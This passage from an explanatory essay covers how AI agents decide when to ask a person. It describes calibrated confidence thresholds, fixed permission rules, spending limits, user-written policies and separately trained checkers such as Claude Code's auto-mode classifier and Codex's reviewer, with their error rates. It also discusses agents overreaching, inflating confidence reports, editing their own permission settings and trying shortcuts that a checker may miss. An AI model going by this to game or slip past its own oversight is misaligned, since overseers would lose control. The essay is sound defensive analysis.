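where k is the number of wrong actions in n held-out cases. With 59 cases, this allows two wrong actions. The rule is more lenient partly because it promises less. The 5% is an average over all the samples that the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold with a higher rate. It is also a share of all cases, so if the system handles half of them, up to 10% of its actions can be wrong.

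Both guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. Otherwise, a model that looks well calibrated on one dataset can be overconfident on others. The model that Damani and colleagues trained only on correctness reported a confidence between 0.85 and 1 on almost everything. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, because it was right about 90% of the time. But across all six unfamiliar datasets, its answers with a stated confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 were right only about 30% of the time.

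New labels don't always repair a threshold after such a change. Doku argues that when users' preferences shift over time, the score itself can stop tracking errors, and then no threshold on it will work well. In the test on film ratings, accuracy fell three times as the threshold went up. Switching to scores that used disagreement between models or the age of the data reduced this to one or two falls.

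Retraining voids the guarantee even if the cases stay the same, because the held-out test applied to only one set of weights. After an update, a report of 0.9 may correspond to a different chance of being right. Random variation alone can cause this, but a reward for getting past the gate predictably pushes reports up toward the certified threshold. An operator who keeps the old threshold would then see coverage rise and might mistake it for progress. Each update needs its own test on labelled cases not used in training.

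## Permission checks that the agent's training cannot adjust

A threshold on an agent's confidence report works only while later training doesn't change how the agent reports its confidence. A designer can avoid relying on the report by having something other than the agent decide when to ask a person. This can be a written rule, a spending limit, a list of permissions from the user, or a second model whose weights the agent's training never updates.

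### Fixed rules

The simplest gate depends only on the kind of action, not on confidence. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents build scientific computations and run them on clusters that many researchers share. By default, agents need the user's approval to submit work to the cluster, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Agents may edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory.

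A rule like this does not use a score that training could inflate. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules. Instructions in a prompt can change what the model attempts, but not what the program allows.

Requiring the agent to always ask before one category of action sets its threshold for that category to 1. If an error is as bad as 1,000 reviews, this is right when the agent errs more than once in 1,000 cases. If it errs only once in 10,000, each review prevents an expected loss equal to 0.1 of a review, for a net loss of 0.9. Such rules therefore suit rare, irreversible actions better than common ones, where the reviews add up and people stop reading the requests.

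A fixed rule can also determine what happens when nobody answers a permission request. Claude Code has a special check for commands that would delete critical locations, such as the user's home directory. In its auto mode, where a classifier otherwise takes the place of the user's approval, Claude Code shows such a command to the user in the terminal and denies it if they don't answer within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further such commands immediately until the user sends a new message. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some deletions and recommends also using the operating system to limit which files a command can touch. Other fixed rules can also miss harmful actions, because they recognize actions by their form rather than by the effects that cause harm.

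### Spending limits

For a payment, the amount is a rough measure of how bad an error would be. If a wrong payment loses its whole amount, a, the system should ask when (1 − p)·a is greater than c_r, which means when

a > c_r/(1 − p).

If 1% of an agent's payments are wrong and a review takes $2 worth of someone's time, a person should review payments above $200. If 4% are wrong, the limit should be $50. A fixed limit applies one average error rate to every payment, so it sends too many routine large bills to a person and too few odd small purchases, but the agent can't raise it by reporting more confidence.

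To cap total spending, the gate has to record earlier payments, because a limit on each payment would still let 100 payments of $50 add up to $5,000. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing policy engines, the programs that apply access rules, are a poor fit for agents partly because they evaluate each request separately. Tallam's design tracks the session, so an agent that has read confidential content could lose permission to send data outside the company. The gate can also escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions or undo an action. Tallam has tested the core of the design, which takes less than ten microseconds per decision, but not the whole system with working agents.

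### Rules that users write

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the August 2026 experiment on user-written permissions that Salerno and colleagues cite. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven overreached, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

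One group of participants approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | User-written rules |
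|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the participant was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The users' own rules gave the weakest protection, although only the difference from the first group remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned some later recruits to the third group without randomizing, and no participant risked real money or data.

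The rules failed mainly because participants left most decisions for later. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group did so under an "allow" rule. In the private-information category, every action was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. They could not have known that every action would be overreach when they wrote their rules. A spending limit would not have helped much, because the two unrequested purchases were for $12 and $25.

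In the second group, the model referred all seven overreaching actions and three of the eleven necessary ones to the participants. The participants approved nearly half of the overreaching actions. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach but also those three necessary actions.

User-written rules also need a way to sort actions into the user's categories. Yan built a language-model classifier that sorts them using each tool's name, description and list of inputs, but the experiment used categories that the researcher had checked. In a simulation, "never" rules that relied on the classifier missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and stopped 4% of the tools they should not have stopped.

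### A separately trained checker

In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model of the same name to label each action that another agent proposes as "execute", "ask" or "refuse". "Ask" covers actions that depend on what the user wants, such as opening one of two files with the same name, and single actions with large effects, such as a big payment that the user seems to have authorized. "Refuse" covers actions that the model should reject whatever the user intends, such as stealing credentials.

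To produce training data, agents carried out tasks on working copies of business software, and the researchers added cases from public benchmarks. Two language models labelled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements. The checker therefore learns from these labels and not from whether the agent finishes its task. In use, it refuses if that is its most probable answer. Otherwise it executes the action when

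P(execute)/(P(execute) + P(ask)) ≥ τ.

The operator sets τ after training. Chen and colleagues looked for the τ that minimized the rate of needless questions plus the rate of missed ones. It was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system. Chow's formula can't be used to set τ, because the labels already reflect the stakes, so τ is not a required chance of being right.

Across all the test software, with τ at 0.68, the checker agreed with the labels on 91.0% of 1,436 actions. It asked about 5.1% of the actions it should have let through and let through 5.0% of those it should have asked about. Claude Opus 4.7, which had a prompt but no training on these labels, was 72.7% accurate. Its corresponding error rates were 13.5% and 14.8%. The researchers chose 0.68 using the test set, but a threshold chosen on separate data gave almost the same results. On an email service that was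 not in the training data, accuracy fell to 85.4%, and the checker asked about 16.5% of the actions it should have let through.

The checker can also use notes about a user's preferences. In cases where such a note changed the right answer, the checker was 87.0% accurate, compared with 56.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. In a separate test, outdated or contradictory notes lowered the checker's accuracy from 87% to 81%.

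Doubtful actions are much more common in this test than they would be in ordinary work. Suppose only one action in 100 warrants a question. With the same error rates, the checker would ask 95 necessary questions and 500 needless ones in 10,000 actions. An operator would be tempted to lower τ, but that would also let through more of the actions a person should see.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, combines fixed rules, user permissions and a checker model. In one case, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" responded with a command to delete branches from a shared server. Claude Code first compares such a command with the written rules. A "deny" rule would stop it, an "ask" rule would ask the user to approve it, and a narrow "allow" rule would let it run.

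If no rule applies, the command reaches the allowlist. The allowlist permits read-only actions, such as file searches, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later. Deleting branches from a server is neither, so that command goes to the classifier, a separate Claude model.

The classifier starts with a fast filter, which gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags the command, the same model reviews the same information, this time reasoning about what the command would do and whether the user authorized it. Anthropic gives this deletion as an example of a command that auto mode would block because the request was vague and the action is irreversible.

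The agent then receives the reason for the denial and is told to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. It could delete only the local branches or ask the user. If the user replies by naming the branches to delete from the server, the classifier can count that as approval.

#### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Otherwise the agent could argue, for example, that the user had already approved a deletion. Auto mode also withholds command output from the classifier, because an attacker might have planted instructions in a file or web page.

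Anthropic tried including both, and the classifier did worse on the company's test of overreaching actions. A version that saw only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly requested because it couldn't see their messages.

Leaving out the agent's explanations closes one route by which task reward could influence the gate, since better arguments no longer affect the decision, but it also deprives the classifier of useful context. If an agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Claude Code now supplies some facts directly, such as whether a project has unsaved changes that a command might discard, so the classifier doesn't depend on the agent's account of them.

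#### Standing permissions and the agent's settings

Claude Code applies written permission rules before the classifier checks a command, so a broad rule, such as one that lets any Python command run, would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Auto mode therefore suspends broad permissions but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. Users can also suspend every permission for shell commands, since even a narrow rule may allow a harmful variation that its author did not foresee.

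An agent that could edit its own permission settings could remove every other check. Auto mode's default rules therefore block such changes, and edits to the files that hold those settings go to the classifier even if a user's rule allows them. Thareja and colleagues give the same reason for requiring approval before an agent writes outside the project folders. The classifier also ignores custom auto mode rules in a project's own settings files because, Anthropic explains, a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own exceptions. An agent trained to finish tasks would have an incentive to make any edit that prevents later denials.

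#### After repeated denials

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. Users can't change these limits. When auto mode first came out, a run with no user present ended when it reached either limit. Now the agent keeps working, but the blocked action still doesn't run.

The limit gives only partial protection against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each overreaching attempt, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The real figure could well be lower, because the classifier probably tends to give similar commands the same verdict.

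### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

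With only 52 cases, a measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast filter, so the miss rate on new cases may be higher.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) but did not mention overwriting the shared history. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) lists unclear authorization rules as one cause of checkers' errors, along with poor judgment and missing information about what an action would affect. In its benchmark, an action counts as authorized only if everything it explicitly targets is on a list of things the agent may change, but users seldom write such a list.

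The reasoning stage prevents about 8.1 needless blocks per 100 ordinary actions but adds about 10.4 misses per 100 overreaching ones. If one action in 1,000 overreaches, this is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. A needless block usually just makes the agent retry once, so losing a team's work could easily be more than 780 times as bad. If only one action in 10,000 overreaches, the limit rises to about 7,800 times. Under Chow's rule, the most harmful actions would get a stricter check. Auto mode has a stricter check for sending code or secrets outside the company, which the classifier should block even if the user approves.

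Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that scored at least 7 out of 10 for severity, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison covers only flagged sessions, and users who approve actions manually may do different work from those in auto mode. It is therefore weaker evidence than Anthropic's study of paid testers, who caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did.

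OpenAI has built a similar checker for its coding agent, Codex, which normally works inside a restricted environment called a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions in a synthetic test. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, but this doesn't show that the approvals were right if those users approved requests out of habit.

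### What training can still change

None of these designs lets the agent's training adjust the threshold directly, but other things can change when the system asks.

| Design | Who sets the threshold | On what data | What could still move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Designer or user | Often none, only a judgment about harm | Edits to the rule, or actions in a form it doesn't recognize |
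| Spending limit | Account holder | Amounts and, ideally, past error rates | A shift to smaller payments, unless the limit covers the total |
| User-written rules (Yan) | User | Two example actions per category | Habitual approvals under "ask", or errors in sorting actions |
| Safety Sentry (Chen and colleagues) | Operator, after training | Labelled actions from business software and benchmarks | Unfamiliar software, a different agent or outdated notes about the user |
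| Auto mode (Anthropic) | Anthropic, with changes by organizations and users | Employees' sessions and simulated attacks | A new classifier model, or added exceptions |
| Codex's reviewer (Trębacz and colleagues) | OpenAI | Past user approvals and synthetic tests | A new reviewer model, or tuning toward past approvals |

Auto mode has no numerical threshold. The classifier's instructions and the model that follows them determine how doubtful an action must be before auto mode blocks it. The published error rates come from a version that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the default is now Sonnet 5, so the effective threshold may have changed even where the rules stayed the same. Developers can also add exceptions that override an organization's ordinary block rules, though not its strictest ones.

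Changes to the classifier therefore need fresh tests. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with simulated dangerous actions, Anthropic strengthened the classifier against one set of attacks. Apollo then tested the new version on another set that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

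#### The agent's incentive

Trębacz and colleagues separate the reviewer from the agent because optimizing an agent to complete tasks pushes it to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Separation prevents that optimization from changing the reviewer's weights, but it still affects which actions the agent chooses.

Suppose a safe route completes a task 70% of the time and an unauthorized shortcut always completes it. The checker lets the shortcut through with probability m. If it blocks the shortcut, the agent takes the safe route and loses d points for the delay. Trying the shortcut first earns more reward when

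0.3m > (1 − m)·d.

With m at 0.17, this holds whenever d is below about 0.06, so training favors trying the shortcut every time if denials carry almost no penalty. If d is 0.2, training favors the shortcut only when m is above 0.40. A larger penalty for denials discourages an ordinary attempt, but it also increases the gain from finding a version that the checker usually passes. Developers could instead use a more careful grader than the deployed checker and penalize any overreach it recognizes.

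A checker's error rate can vary with the agent it checks, even without such an incentive. Chen and colleagues ran Safety Sentry on the actions of two agent models, each in two software frameworks. The share of actions that the checker let through when it should have asked ranged from 5.5% to 14.7%, though none of the agents had been trained against it. OpenAI monitors Codex for attempts to game its reviewer. In describing their checkers, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says whether the agents were trained with the checker switched on, so nobody outside the companies can tell how strongly training has favored actions that pass.

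#### The checker's incentive

Developers have reason to make a checker interrupt less, because one that users leave on can prevent more harm than a stricter one that they turn off. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that after repeated false denials, users may turn a checker off or grant broader permissions, and so lose its protection.

Users notice a needless block immediately, but they may not notice a missed overreach until weeks later, if ever. If developers hear about every needless block but only one missed overreach in three, tuning the checker to reduce complaints has the same effect as training an agent on an incomplete reward. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, which gives the checker more to catch.
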